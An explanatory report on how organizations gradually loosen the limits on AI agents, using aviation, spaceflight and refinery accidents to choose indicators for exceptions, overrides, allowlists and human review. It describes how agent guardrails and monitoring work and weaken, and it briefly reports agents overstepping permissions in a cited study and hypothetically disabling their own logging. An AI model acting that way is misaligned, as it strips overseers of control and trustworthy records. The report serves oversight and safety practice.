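# Leading indicators of organizational drift in AI agent autonomy

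## What drift in agent autonomy is and what could be measured

Organizational drift in AI agent autonomy is the process by which a company or public body gradually loosens the limits it set on its AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a database. Each call, such as running a command or sending a message, is an agent action. Organizations loosen the limits because people tire of approving harmless requests, because a deadline comes up, or because nothing went wrong after the last relaxation and the next one looks safe too. Investigators of spaceflight and aviation accidents have found the same process after the fact. An organization might be able to stop the drift if it could see it in its own records before anyone was harmed. Safety specialists call measures meant for this purpose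 leading indicators.

### How an organization limits an agent

A control is any measure meant to stop or catch a harmful agent action. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has most of the common kinds. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it asks a person for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Each request is called a permission prompt and covers one action.

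A user who is tired of approving the same test command can write an allow-rule, which lets the agent run that command without asking. The full set of these rules is the allowlist. Anthropic also provides ask rules, which force a prompt, and deny rules, which block an action. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow-rules, and applies the first match. Because the software enforces the rules, an instruction to the model can change what the agent attempts but not what it is permitted to do. An allow-rule can cover anything from a single test command to every command the shell can run.

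A guardrail is an automatic rule or classifier that blocks or flags an agent action. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier is a second AI model that reviews actions in the user's place. By default it blocks production deployments and mass deletion of cloud storage, among many other things. An override is a single decision to let an action go ahead although a guardrail blocked or flagged it. A user can often override a block by naming the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers only that action. An administrator can make a more lasting change by giving the classifier a list of code repositories and domains the organization trusts, so that, as Anthropic puts it, "it stops blocking routine internal operations." The most permissive mode skips nearly all checks, including permission prompts and the classifier, but still enforces deny rules.

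An exception, which some industries call a waiver, is a recorded permission to depart from a rule for a stated case or period. For example, a team might be allowed to let its agent write to the production database until a migration is finished. Exceptions are usually kept outside the software, in a ticket or a policy register.

The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without user involvement, and argues that developers can choose it separately from the agent's capability. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action. For an organization that runs agents, the useful quantity is granted autonomy, meaning what the agent may do without a person's consent. It can change quickly, even while the model and tools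 stay the same. For example, when Claude Code asks about a shell command, one of the answers it may offer is to approve the command and switch the session to auto mode.

### How practice moves toward the edge

The standard case of organizational drift is the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch them. After the second flight, in November 1981, an inspection showed that gas had eroded one ring by 0.053 inches. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that both organizations responded to such damage by raising the amount they called acceptable. In March 1983, less than a week before a launch, NASA exempted this joint from its rule that shuttle systems must be able to survive a failure. When more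 erosion turned up in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that it could reach 0.090 inches at most, and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches gone. Flights continued until 28 January 1986, when a joint failed during launch and seven people died.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls this process the normalization of deviance. People make a series of decisions that each seem sensible, and come to accept as normal a condition that would alarm outsiders. NASA's engineers had many warnings that were easy to explain away. After a flight with damage, the next would have little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some incidents were so odd that nobody expected a repeat. Later, erosion happened so regularly that it seemed to prove the machine was behaving as predicted. The formal reviewers before each launch relied on the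 project groups' own analysis, so they approved the pattern. Vaughan had set out to study rule-breaking but instead found "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules," as quoted in the aviation consultancy Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Counting violations would therefore have missed much of the drift, but counting waivers or plotting the erosion limit over time might have shown some of it.

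Vaughan's account explains how people come to accept each step, and *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains why the steps tend to go the same way. Rasmussen described work as moving within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. People vary how they work from day to day, which he compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Management pushes work away from economic failure, and workers push it away from overload. Combined with the random variation, these two steady pressures move work toward the safety limit. Backup defences make this migration harder to notice, because a breach of one defence has no immediate visible effect while the others hold.

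This account fits AI agents well. Waiting for approval costs money and giving it takes attention, and an allow-rule quickly reduces both. The team that manages the guardrail may relax it because people review the risky actions anyway, while the reviewers may speed up because the guardrail has already checked those actions. Neither group sees the other's safety margin shrink. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a simulation study, turned Rasmussen's sketch into a working model and reproduced the migration he described. This is some evidence that the account is coherent, but it doesn't show how often real organizations follow it.

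In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker named the process "drift into failure" and documented a case almost step by step. Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed in 2000 after a screw assembly in the tail, worn from lack of grease, failed. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing the part every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 the airline switched to greasing every eight months, which for its aircraft meant about 2,550 hours. No single increase after 1985 exceeded 60%, but the final interval was more than three and a half times the 1985 one and about eight times the original recommendation. Dekker says no one broke a rule in extending the intervals. He also reports that the recovered screw showed no evidence of adequate greasing at the last scheduled service, so a botched or skipped job may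 have mattered as much as the longer interval.

In Dekker's view, the steps continued because feedback was lopsided. An airline can immediately measure the hours it saves by greasing less often, but nobody can easily say how much safety it gave up. Each uneventful flight then seems to confirm the choice. The case fits Rasmussen's statement that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." The airline had a direct measure of danger, a periodic check that gauged wear on the thread in thousandths of an inch. But nobody required the technicians to record the readings, and the manufacturer had shown no interest in them.

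Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's idea to the companies that build AI models. The mechanisms they describe include production pressure and the habit of treating past success as proof of safety. They argue by analogy from three disasters and concede that such cases cannot establish how often these dynamics end in failure. Organizations that only run agents are a different setting, with the practical advantage that their software can log every prompt, block and approval.

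### What does not count as drift

Drift is the gradual movement of practice away from approved limits without a decision based on evidence that the new practice is safe. The definition requires evidence because drift can occur even when someone approves the change. Officials signed the O-ring waiver, and the regulator agreed to the longer gaps between Alaska Airlines' wear checks.

An organization can widen its agents' autonomy a great deal without drifting. Suppose a team wants its agent to merge small code changes unreviewed. For a month, people still check every merge and count how many they would have stopped, and the team decides based on that number. This widening is deliberate and may well be wise. Claimed evidence is more useful if it would have looked different had the new practice been dangerous. The results of the month of checked merges would have, but "we have done it since spring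 and nothing happened" mostly would not. The O-ring calculation falls somewhere in between, because the laboratory test was real evidence that a damaged ring could hold pressure but left open whether engineers understood why gas was reaching the rings at all.

The limits on an agent's autonomy can change without anyone in the organization changing them. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has started terminal sessions in auto mode by default on every plan, while earlier versions did so only on certain plans. Administrators can turn auto mode off, and a starting mode that the user or organization has already set generally stays in force. If a firm had set nothing, a software update would send more of its agents' actions to a classifier instead of a person. Anthropic chose that default, and the firm would have made its own decision about it only if someone there had looked at the change.

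Organizational drift also differs from change in the model's own behaviour, though the vocabulary overlaps. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use "authorization drift" for an agent that oversteps its permissions during a task with no attacker involved, as when an agent asked to draft a follow-up email searches a manager's mailbox for extra detail. They tested 13 models on tasks that each offered a tempting unauthorized shortcut, and the more capable models took one in 43% to 61% of runs. The tasks were a stress test, so the figures are weak evidence of everyday rates. In organizational drift, by contrast, somebody has granted the agent access to the mailbox, perhaps because it kept asking. The two can compound, since the control an organization relaxes may be the one that would have caught an overreaching model.

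### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator measures harm or operational failures that have already happened, such as deleted customer records or outages that an agent caused. A leading indicator measures, before harm occurs, how well controls are working. Specialists dispute exactly how to distinguish the two. For agents, the obvious candidates for leading indicators are the number of exceptions in force, how often people override guardrails, how much the allowlist permits, how long reviewers take, and the rejection rate (the share of reviewed agent actions that reviewers refuse).

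Lagging indicators show drift poorly because serious harm is rare. Suppose looser controls double the chance of a harmful action, from one in a million to two in a million. Over a month of 200,000 actions, an organization with tighter controls has about an 82% chance of seeing no harm, and one with looser controls about 67%, so a month without harm is weak evidence of which controls are in place. Dekker adds that the definition of an incident can also drift. Before 1985, a mechanic at Alaska Airlines might have reported a wear check that hadn't been done by 2,500 hours. By 1996, the official schedule allowed about 9,550 hours before the check.

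### An invented firm

The difficulty is easier to see with figures. The invented firm below runs agents, sends some of their actions to human reviewers, and keeps decent records.

| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Actions sent for human review | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Rejection rate | 6% | 3% |
| Median review time | 40 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Exceptions in force | 30 | 75 |
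| Incidents | 0 | 0 |

Month 1 is the baseline, the reference level against which later values are compared. By month 6, the reviewed share of the firm's actions had fallen from 2% to 1.5%, and the number of actions that no person looked at had roughly doubled, from 98,000 to 197,000. Reviewers refused 120 actions in the first month and 90 in the sixth, even though they reviewed more actions in the sixth. Exceptions rose two and a half times while actions doubled. A suspicious reader might see this as drift, with people clicking "approve" out of habit and leaving temporary permissions open.

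The firm's managers could explain each of these changes. Perhaps they switched to a better model that proposes fewer bad actions. The review screen may now put the relevant detail at the top, so that 15 seconds is enough, and the new exceptions may be for new teams, each with a good reason and an end date. The managers might also say they moved routine requests onto the allowlist, but that explanation is harder to reconcile with the rest. Removing harmless requests from review should leave a larger share of doubtful ones and raise the rejection rate, unless the agent improved enough to offset this.

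Nor does month 1 have any special claim to be right. The firm may have been over-cautious then, or already too lax.

The table leaves out the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous actions put before reviewers that they refuse. Suppose all 90 refusals in month 6 were of dangerous actions. The table would look the same whether reviewers had seen 100 dangerous actions and refused 90% of them, or had seen 180 and let half through. The firm could estimate the catch rate with planted tests, which are harmless requests made to look dangerous. It could also look up who decided that 1.5% was enough review, and what evidence they had.

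## Choosing what to count: lessons from safety-critical industries

An organization that runs AI agents can count far more things in its logs than anyone could watch, so it has to choose. Oil and chemical companies have faced a similar choice for decades. One of them watched the wrong number for years before a fatal explosion, and the debate over what was wrong with that number produced a practical rule for choosing better ones.

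### A refinery with a good safety record

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a hydrocarbon processing unit when a distillation tower flooded and its pressure rose too high. Hydrocarbons shot out of a vent stack, and the explosions that followed killed 15 workers and injured 180, according to *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*, a summary by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). Many of the victims were in or around work trailers near the stack.

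Managers at BP's Texas City refinery tracked safety by the recordable injury rate, which covers the injuries that US employers must report to the workplace safety regulator, typically from slips, trips and falls. In *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins puts the refinery's rate at one third of the industry average, citing CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). BP's chief executive praised 2004 as the refinery's "best year ever" for safety, according to CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). The recordable injury rate leaves out deaths, and three people died at the site that year, two of them in accidents involving the refining process.

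Meanwhile, losses of containment, in which material escapes from the pipes and vessels meant to hold it, rose 52% at Texas City, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP collected this number too, but Hopkins judges that it didn't matter to the company, which tied bonuses to injuries instead.

The Baker Panel, an independent inquiry that the CSB had called for, reported on BP's US refineries in 2007. It found that BP had taken a low injury rate as a sign that the refining process was under control. In one passage, however, the panel attributed the problem to timing, because BP had relied on lagging, after-the-fact indicators instead of leading, predictive ones and so could not detect that conditions were deteriorating.

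Hopkins thinks that passage misidentifies the fault, and that the injury rate misled BP because it measured the wrong hazard. Falls and vehicle accidents cause most workplace injuries, and they have little to do with whether a tower might overflow. Safety specialists put the first kind of hazard under personal safety and the second under process safety. No airline, Hopkins notes, would judge the safety of its flights by how often its staff hurt themselves at work. The share of staff wearing safety boots would have been a leading indicator of the same hazard, but BP would have learned just as little about the tower from it. The measure that did show trouble, the spill count, was a lagging indicator as the panel used the term. The panel also recommended that BP adopt a lagging indicator, a combined count of fires, explosions, releases and process-related injuries.

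Some in the industry still treated a low injury rate as a sign of overall safety after the explosion. In 2010, a trade association gave CITGO's Corpus Christi refinery a national award for its low injury rate in 2009, the same year that, the CSB notes, the refinery had a major fire and a release of hydrofluoric acid.

For a firm that runs agents, failed tasks, wrong answers and customer complaints are the equivalent of slips and trips in industrial safety. They are frequent and easy to count, and the firm can often reduce them by switching to a better model. But a falling complaint rate is no evidence that anything would stop an agent from deleting a production database. To find that out, the firm has to start from the harm it fears, list the controls meant to prevent it, and count something about those controls.

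### Activity, failed checks and failures in use

Once an organization has the right hazard in view, the words "leading" and "lagging" give it surprisingly little help in choosing an indicator. Hopkins found the Baker Panel using "lagging" in several senses. Sometimes it meant harm. Elsewhere it included failures of alarms and instruments, which may hurt nobody, and in another passage it meant anything an organization learns by reacting to events, as opposed to planned inspection. He proposed sorting indicators by what they count:

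- **Type A, safety activity done.** An example is the share of alarm tests that staff carry out on schedule.
- **Type B, failures found by checks.** An example is the share of alarms that fail when staff test them.
- **Type C, failures in use.** An example is the number of alarms that fail when the plant actually needs them.

A plant can complete every alarm test on time and still find that many alarms are broken, so the number of completed tests doesn't measure whether the alarms work. Hopkins observes that the Baker Panel's examples of active monitoring were all counts of activity, such as completed risk assessments. A company that followed these examples could have reported that it was checking its equipment without reporting what the checks found.

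The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had already published a guide in 2006, *Developing process safety indicators*. It built on the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each control is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. HSE's innovation was to assign leading and lagging indicators to each control separately, so that a company could see which control was weakening. But Hopkins showed that the guide sorted the three types in three incompatible ways.

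| What the indicator counts | HSE's formal definition | Most of HSE's examples | HSE's input/outcome distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Safety activity done | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| B. Failures found by checks | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| C. Failures in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Under the formal definition, leading indicators reveal holes during routine checks and lagging indicators reveal them after an incident, so the number of checks done is neither. Yet HSE's examples of leading indicators include many such activity counts. The guide also describes leading indicators as inputs and lagging indicators as outcomes. On that reading, an alarm that fails a test is an outcome, just like one that fails in use, and one of HSE's examples of a lagging indicator does count alarms that fail "either in use or during testing".

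Hopkins considers the usage in most of the examples reasonable, with activity and failed checks as leading indicators and failures in use as lagging ones. But he sees little point in defending it, because companies he had studied chose indicators without caring which label applied. The labels can still do harm in a report to senior managers. If one department's "leading indicator" is the number of guardrail tests it ran and another's is the number of tests its guardrail failed, managers should want the first to rise and the second to fall, so a chart combining them would be meaningless.

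### How far upstream to go

Hopkins's rule for choosing among the types depends on how close an event is to harm and how often it happens. Failures in use are the best indicator when they happen often enough to form a rate, because each one means that some of the barriers to an accident have already failed. The organization should track that rate and reduce it. If such failures are too rare, it should move back along the chain of events toward checks and activity, but only until it finds something it can count.

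He illustrates the rule with Chinese coal mines, where by his figure well over 10,000 miners were then dying each year. If the industry doubled its safety audits and just as many miners kept dying, nobody should conclude that the mines had become safer. People can also raise activity counts by doing the work less well. For example, a company can train more staff by shortening the course, and can do so in good conscience.

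How often an event occurs depends on the scale at which it is counted, which Hopkins calls a zoom effect. A fatality rate can be a sensible indicator for a whole industry but useless for a single site that goes years without a death. The same should hold for agents. A company that sells an agent to thousands of customers may see enough destructive commands among them to plot a monthly rate. A bank with forty agents might see one in two years, and would have to count something more common, such as dangerous commands that its guardrail missed but a reviewer caught.

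A rare event can be an important warning even though it makes a poor indicator, because it happens too seldom to show a trend. Before the 1998 explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, staff saw an unusual cold-temperature incident that Hopkins says the company should have treated as a warning. An agent that tried even once to switch off its own logging would likewise deserve an investigation the same day. Organizations therefore need a way to report odd events alongside the indicators they track.

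Some safety officials prefer earlier indicators. At a CSB (2012) public hearing on indicators, the agency's regional director Donald Holmstrom compared heavy reliance on lagging indicators to driving by looking in the rear-view mirror. He argued that often only chance, such as the lack of a spark, separates a small release from a catastrophe, so a company learns more from weaknesses in its safety systems than from rare disasters. This is a good argument against counting only disasters, but a weaker one against Hopkins, who wants companies to count releases whether or not they ignite.

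The rule is hard to apply where the first failure could be catastrophic. A chemical plant can have hundreds of small spills, but if an agent holds the only credentials to a firm's backups, the firm cannot wait for several deletions before it calculates a failure rate. It has to rely on tests instead. Counting failures in use is safe only where another control can prevent serious harm when the first one fails.

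Drift can also make it misleading to measure activity against a schedule, because the schedule itself can drift. Alaska Airlines could have reported 100% of greasings done on time even as it lengthened the interval between them. Likewise, a firm that tracks the share of required reviews completed can keep reporting 100% while it shortens the list of actions that require review, so that people check less and less of what its agents do. It would do better to track the share of all agent actions that a person reviews.

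### A standard with four tiers

The oil industry's attempt to put such counts on a common footing is API Recommended Practice 754, a voluntary standard issued by the American Petroleum Institute (API). It grew out of a recommendation that the CSB made to the institute and the United Steelworkers union after Texas City. The union withdrew from the drafting committee in August 2009 in protest at the committee's balance, and API published the first edition in April 2010. It arranges indicators by severity:

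- **Tier 1** covers losses of containment with the gravest consequences, such as a death or a large fire.
- **Tier 2** covers losses of containment with lesser consequences.
- **Tier 3** covers challenges to a safety system, such as a relief valve opening because pressure has passed its limit.
- **Tier 4** covers the performance of barriers and management systems, such as whether inspections and training happen on time.

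Tier 3 is the most interesting tier for agents. When a relief valve opens, the valve has worked, but something upstream has gone wrong. Similarly, when a guardrail blocks an agent's command to wipe a server, the guardrail has worked, but whatever was supposed to keep the agent from attempting the command, such as its instructions, has failed.

The CSB's evaluation of the first edition supports Hopkins's point about frequency. Manuel Gomez, the agency's director of recommendations, told the CSB hearing that most sites would have too few Tier 1 and Tier 2 events to show a trend. According to a statistician hired by the agency, the annual rate at many sites with as many as 500 to 1,000 workers would have to double before the change could be distinguished from chance. Tiers 3 and 4 had enough events but no common definitions. Each site chose its own measures, and API did not require sites to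 convert them into rates, so Gomez compared them to school grades in which one company's A could be another's C minus.

API and the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, revised their guidance together in 2021. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) describes the changes. API now requires companies to report the severity of each Tier 1 event, which is more informative than a count alone. The two bodies also downgraded corrosive chemicals, because spills of these had tended to do less damage than spills of toxic or flammable ones. Outdoor releases of strong acids moved from Tier 1 to the lowest category of Tier 2, and releases of moderate acids dropped out of both tiers. CCPS acknowledges that companies may therefore report fewer events even if they spill as much acid as before.

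The reclassification was done openly and for a reason, but on a chart running through 2021 it would look like an improvement in safety. It may also have worsened the shortage of events that Gomez described. An organization that redefines "dangerous action" or "override" should mark the date on the chart and, if the logs allow, recount the earlier months under the new definition.

Even a familiar term like "fire" can take work to define. Hopkins reports that the Baker Panel needed a list, which included soot inside a distillation tower, a shorted 120-volt switch and a burning vehicle parked beside a unit, but excluded a fire in an office rubbish bin.

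CCPS recommends that companies pick metrics at every tier and lists eleven qualities to look for in them. Several would rule out indicators that a firm running agents might want to use. A metric should be repeatable, meaning two trained people who measure the same event get the same result. "Number of overly broad allow-rules" fails this test unless someone has written down what makes a rule too broad. A metric should also be relevant, so that a value outside the desired range leads to some action. And it should be auditable, which favours figures logged by software over figures staff report about themselves.

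The guide also adds near-miss metrics, a category between lagging and leading metrics that covers both incidents with little or no consequence and weaknesses that a company finds by looking for them. CCPS says that the line between leading and lagging metrics in Tiers 3 and 4 depends on how a company classifies its near misses and how mature its safety programme is. This comes close to conceding Hopkins's view that the distinction is secondary.

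### Deepwater Horizon

The lessons of Texas City also applied to BP's offshore drilling. On 20 April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico led to an explosion and fire on the rig Deepwater Horizon, which killed 11 people. The drilling contractor Transocean operated the rig and supplied most of the crew. Executives were visiting at the time, partly to celebrate the rig's low injury rate.

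By then both companies had leading indicators on paper. The CSB found that BP's 2009 report for the Gulf listed overdue inspections and completed assessments of major accident risk as leading indicators, but gave no figures for them. Transocean counted cards on which crew members noted safe or unsafe behaviour, and required one card per person per day. Workers told investigators that this rule produced needless observations and that meetings focused on the number of cards rather than their content. Some also hesitated to write honest cards because they feared getting a colleague into trouble. About eight months before the blowout, Transocean's president had told his managers that the leading indicators they reported were "all just different incident metrics" and had nothing to do with preventing accidents.

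The CSB suggested indicators that could have been more informative, including kicks, which are unwanted flows of fluid into a well. A kick means that the main barrier has failed and the crew must respond. Transocean recorded 71 kicks across its operations in 2009. Kicks fit Hopkins's rule well because they are barrier failures during operation and close to the feared harm, yet frequent enough across a large company to track as a rate. The company could also measure how quickly the crew shut in the well after each kick.

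CSB also examined records of changes to the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that is supposed to seal a well in an emergency. Transocean's policy classed the preventer as safety-critical and required a risk assessment for every change to it. Of ten change records from 2003 to 2009, only four identified it as safety-critical, and only four said that a risk assessment was needed. Three of the ten, from 2006, 2008 and 2009, dealt with leaks in the same automatic shut-off function, which the crew disabled each time. All three said that a risk assessment was required, and the later two mentioned the earlier leaks, but none recorded the reasoning or how long the crew would work without the function. CSB suspected that the process had become a box-ticking exercise. Counting completed change forms would not have revealed these omissions.

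The other possible indicator was the number of exceptions BP made to its own drilling standard. BP called these dispensations, and the standard allowed them only "in exceptional circumstances". BP processed six for the Macondo well during planning and seven more after drilling began. CSB recommended tracking the number but pointed out that it could mean more than one thing. Several dispensations were justified on the grounds that the standard didn't suit deepwater wells. If so, BP would have needed the same ones for every such well, and the remedy was a better standard. For others, the justification was that conditions that could burst the well's steel lining were very unlikely. In one of these requests, the engineer called the scenario a worst case but added that he had seen it happen.

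CSB concluded that no single metric can define when an organization's attention to major accidents begins to drift. An organization has to compare several indicators, and read the exceptions as well as count them. After the accident, BP's internal investigators also recommended tracking dispensations, activations of the blowout preventer, and overdue maintenance on it. These are plausible choices, but they were all made with hindsight, as CSB admits of its own suggestions. It is hard to judge whether thirteen dispensations is a lot without knowing the number for wells that did not blow out.

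CSB also drew attention to a scheme that the Norwegian oil company Statoil devised in 2001, which includes threat measures, a category missing from API's tiers. These track how much strain conditions such as bad weather, nearby ship traffic or the number of contractors on board put on the controls, compared with what the original risk assessment assumed. For agents, the natural threat measures are the number of actions they take and the number of sensitive systems they can reach. A review team set up for 2,000 requests a month may be unable to keep up with 10,000, even if nobody has changed any rules.

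### Sorting the candidates for agents

Hopkins's types carry over to agents fairly well, with two complications. The first concerns overrides, exceptions and allow-rules. Hopkins lists plant overrides (bypassing safety devices) among the indicators that companies use, but doesn't assign them a type. An override is not necessarily a failure, because the guardrail may have wrongly blocked the action. Overrides, exceptions and allow-rules fit best under type A, because they show how often people set a control aside, which is the reverse of how often they apply it. Like other activity counts, they can show that an organization is relying less on a control, but not whether the organization has become less safe.

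The second complication is that one event can be a failure of one control and a success of another. If a guardrail passes a dangerous command and a reviewer rejects it, the guardrail has failed in use and the review has worked. HSE handles this by tying each indicator to a particular control. The rejection rate is a problem under this approach because, by itself, it doesn't measure any single control.

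The table is this report's own application of Hopkins's types to agents, not part of his work or any industry standard. Under his rule, a firm with enough failures during use to calculate a rate would start with type C.

| Candidate indicator | Type | Control it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all agent actions that a person reviews | A | Human review |
| Median review time | A | Human review |
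| Overrides per 100 guardrail blocks | A | Guardrail |
| Exceptions in force | A | The rules they suspend |
| Share of agent actions that run under an allow-rule | A | Permission prompts |
| Share of allow-rules and exceptions re-examined by their due date | A | Upkeep of permissions |
| Share of planted tests that reviewers wrongly approve | B | Human review |
| Share of dangerous test actions that the guardrail lets through | B | Guardrail |
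| Expired exceptions that an audit finds still in use | B | Time limits on exceptions |
| Allow-rules that an audit finds broader than the work needs | B | Allowlist |
| Dangerous actions that the guardrail passed and a reviewer refused | C | Guardrail |
| Approved actions that staff later had to undo because of their effects | C | Human review |
| Harmful actions that ran under an allow-rule | C | Allowlist |
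| Dangerous actions that the guardrail blocked | C | Instructions meant to keep the agent within its task |
| Incidents that caused harm | C | All controls together |
| Rejection rate | Unclear | Mixes the agent's proposals, the guardrail and human review |

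## Counting exceptions and guardrail overrides

Exceptions and overrides both set a control aside, but they need to be counted differently. Someone grants an exception once, in advance, and it may then cover thousands of agent actions. An override covers a single action, and the person deciding often has a task to finish and only a few seconds to decide. An organization can read all its exceptions, but it will probably have too many overrides for that, so it has to count them and read a sample.

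### The exception register

An exception register lists every permission to depart from a rule, in enough detail that someone who wasn't involved can judge whether each one is still justified. That takes at least six fields. The invented firm might fill them in like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Agents may not write to the production database |
| Scope | The billing team's migration agent, customer-address table only |
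| Reason | The old address format breaks invoices, and the fix has to run on live data |
| Approver | Head of data security, who is not responsible for the migration |
| Expiry | 30 June |
| Compensating measure | Hourly backups, and an engineer checks 50 changed records a day |

A compensating measure protects the organization while the rule doesn't apply. It needs checking as much as the expiry date does, because an exception can stay within its dates and scope long after the engineer has stopped looking at the records. The scope can also be too broad. If the entry had said "the billing team's agents", it would also have covered every agent the team built later.

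The register should also record when each exception was first granted and each date it was later reviewed. The firm can then calculate the number and age of exceptions in force, the number of new exceptions per month, the share renewed and the share past expiry.

The number of exceptions in force can climb even when the number granted each month stays flat. Suppose a firm grants 12 exceptions a month and closes 3. If it has 30 in force in month 1, it will have 75 by month 6, although approvers are no more lenient than before. The total grows because the firm closes too few old exceptions, and a manager who tracked only new ones would miss this.

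An exception's age should be counted from its original grant, even if it has since been renewed. Average ages are misleading while a register is growing, because new exceptions pull them down. If the firm's original 30 exceptions are all still there in month 6, the other 45 are at most five months old, and so is the median. A count of exceptions older than a certain age, for example a year, would be more useful.

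The share renewed is the percentage of exceptions that a firm extends when they reach their expiry date. If 20 of the 75 exceptions in force come due in a quarter and the firm extends 15, the share is 75%. Dividing by all 75 would give a misleadingly low 20%. A high share may mean that approvers extend exceptions without reviewing them, or that the rule doesn't fit the work, as may have been true of some of BP's dispensations at Macondo.

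The share past expiry is the share of exceptions that agents still use after the end date. If the software switches the permission off on that date, the share is always zero, and any pressure to keep exceptions going will appear as renewals. If the date is recorded only in a ticket, the permission may stay active after the register lists the exception as closed, so someone has to compare the register with the agents' actual settings. This comparison may also reveal unregistered exceptions.

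### Three ways to count the same exceptions

The hypothetical firm's exceptions rose from 30 to 75 while its agents' actions doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 a month. Suppose the log also shows that 1,000 actions ran under an exception in month 1 and 12,000 in month 6. The firm could then report the change in three ways.

| Measure | Month 1 | Month 6 | Change | Question for which it is useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
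| Exceptions in force | 30 | 75 | Up 150% | How many permissions does someone have to keep under review? |
| Exceptions per 100,000 agent actions | 30 | 37.5 | Up 25% | Are exceptions growing faster than the use of agents? |
| Share of agent actions under an exception | 1% | 6% | Six times as high | How much of the agents' work falls outside the normal rules? |

The share of actions covered by exceptions matters most for detecting drift. The average exception covered about 33 actions in month 1 and 160 in month 6, so growth in the number of exceptions explains only part of the rise in that share. One broad exception might explain much of the rest. If a single exception covered 9,000 of the 12,000 actions, the other 74 would account for only 1.5% of all agent actions, and the firm would know to read that exception's entry first.

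The rate per 100,000 actions is the easiest of the three to misuse. If the firm's actions had tripled instead of doubled, the same 75 exceptions would have been 25 per 100,000, which would look like an improvement on month 1. But there is no obvious reason a busier agent should need more exceptions. If new teams account for the growth, exceptions per team would be a fairer comparison.

None of the three figures measures severity. The 12,000 actions might be harmless reads from a test table, while one exception used twice could expose the backups. The firm should keep a separate count for the few rules whose breach could be catastrophic.

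### The Space Shuttle's waivers

NASA sorted its exceptions by severity, but so many were in the most severe class that the list became hard to use. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examined this list, the Critical Items List, after the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry that February, killing its crew of seven. The list tracked 5,396 hazards, of which 4,222 were in the class for failures that would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of those 4,222, or 77%. More than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

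The 77% is less serious than it looks, because NASA granted a waiver whenever it couldn't redesign or replace a critical component, and many spacecraft parts can't be duplicated. The lack of review is worse, because the shuttle kept flying during those ten years and every flight produced evidence about its parts. The Board took the lack of review as a sign that NASA wasn't closely monitoring changes in risk.

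NASA's written reasons for waivers were also weak. The Board quoted a 1988 committee that had found few consistent criteria for approving waivers and said the justifications seemed slanted toward proving the design safe. Investigators also found that NASA had accepted risks in related hazard reports "based on experience from previous flights", which is the kind of reasoning that sustains drift.

Few people could have checked the waivers, because only expert users could use the waiver section of the database effectively. The database was also missing data on foam strikes, the hazard that destroyed Columbia. Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the shuttle for years, but staff entered a strike only if someone had formally declared it an anomaly, and this hid the trend. Any log that records an event only after someone decides it matters will have the same weakness.

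Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reported that NASA then cut its waivers of all engineering and safety requirements from nearly 6,000 to about 500 in a two-year review. Thousands had applied to parts that no longer flew, systems that engineers had since redesigned, or procedures that no longer mattered. Others were duplicates, since one type of problem could generate hundreds of waivers.

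Deleting the paperwork for a discarded part doesn't make a flight safer, even though this reduction would look like a 90% improvement on a chart. The review did help the managers who had to read the list, which is how NASA presented it. It also casts some doubt on the Board's statement that risk, "as represented by" the number of critical items and waivers, had grown substantially. If so many waivers were obsolete or duplicates, the total was already a poor measure of risk.

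Organizations could avoid some of this confusion by recording why each exception closed. An exception might close because a migration finished, because it duplicated another entry, or because the organization changed the rule. All three closures shorten the register, but only the first means that an agent has gone back to working under the original rule.

Who approves exceptions also matters. The Board recommended that an independent group, not the shuttle program's managers, have sole authority to grant waivers. A manager with a launch date to meet has a reason to approve exceptions, and so does the head of a team whose agent is stuck.

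### Bypassed devices in process plants

Process plants keep a similar record for safety devices. An automatic trip might close a valve when a sensor shows that a tank is too full. To test or repair the sensor without stopping the plant, technicians have to bypass the trip temporarily. In the bypass log they record the device, the reason, who authorized the bypass, when it began and when it must end. They also record what replaces the trip during the bypass, such as an operator who watches a separate gauge. At the end of a shift, the crew hands the list of open bypasses to the next crew. When the work is finished, someone signs that the device is back in service.

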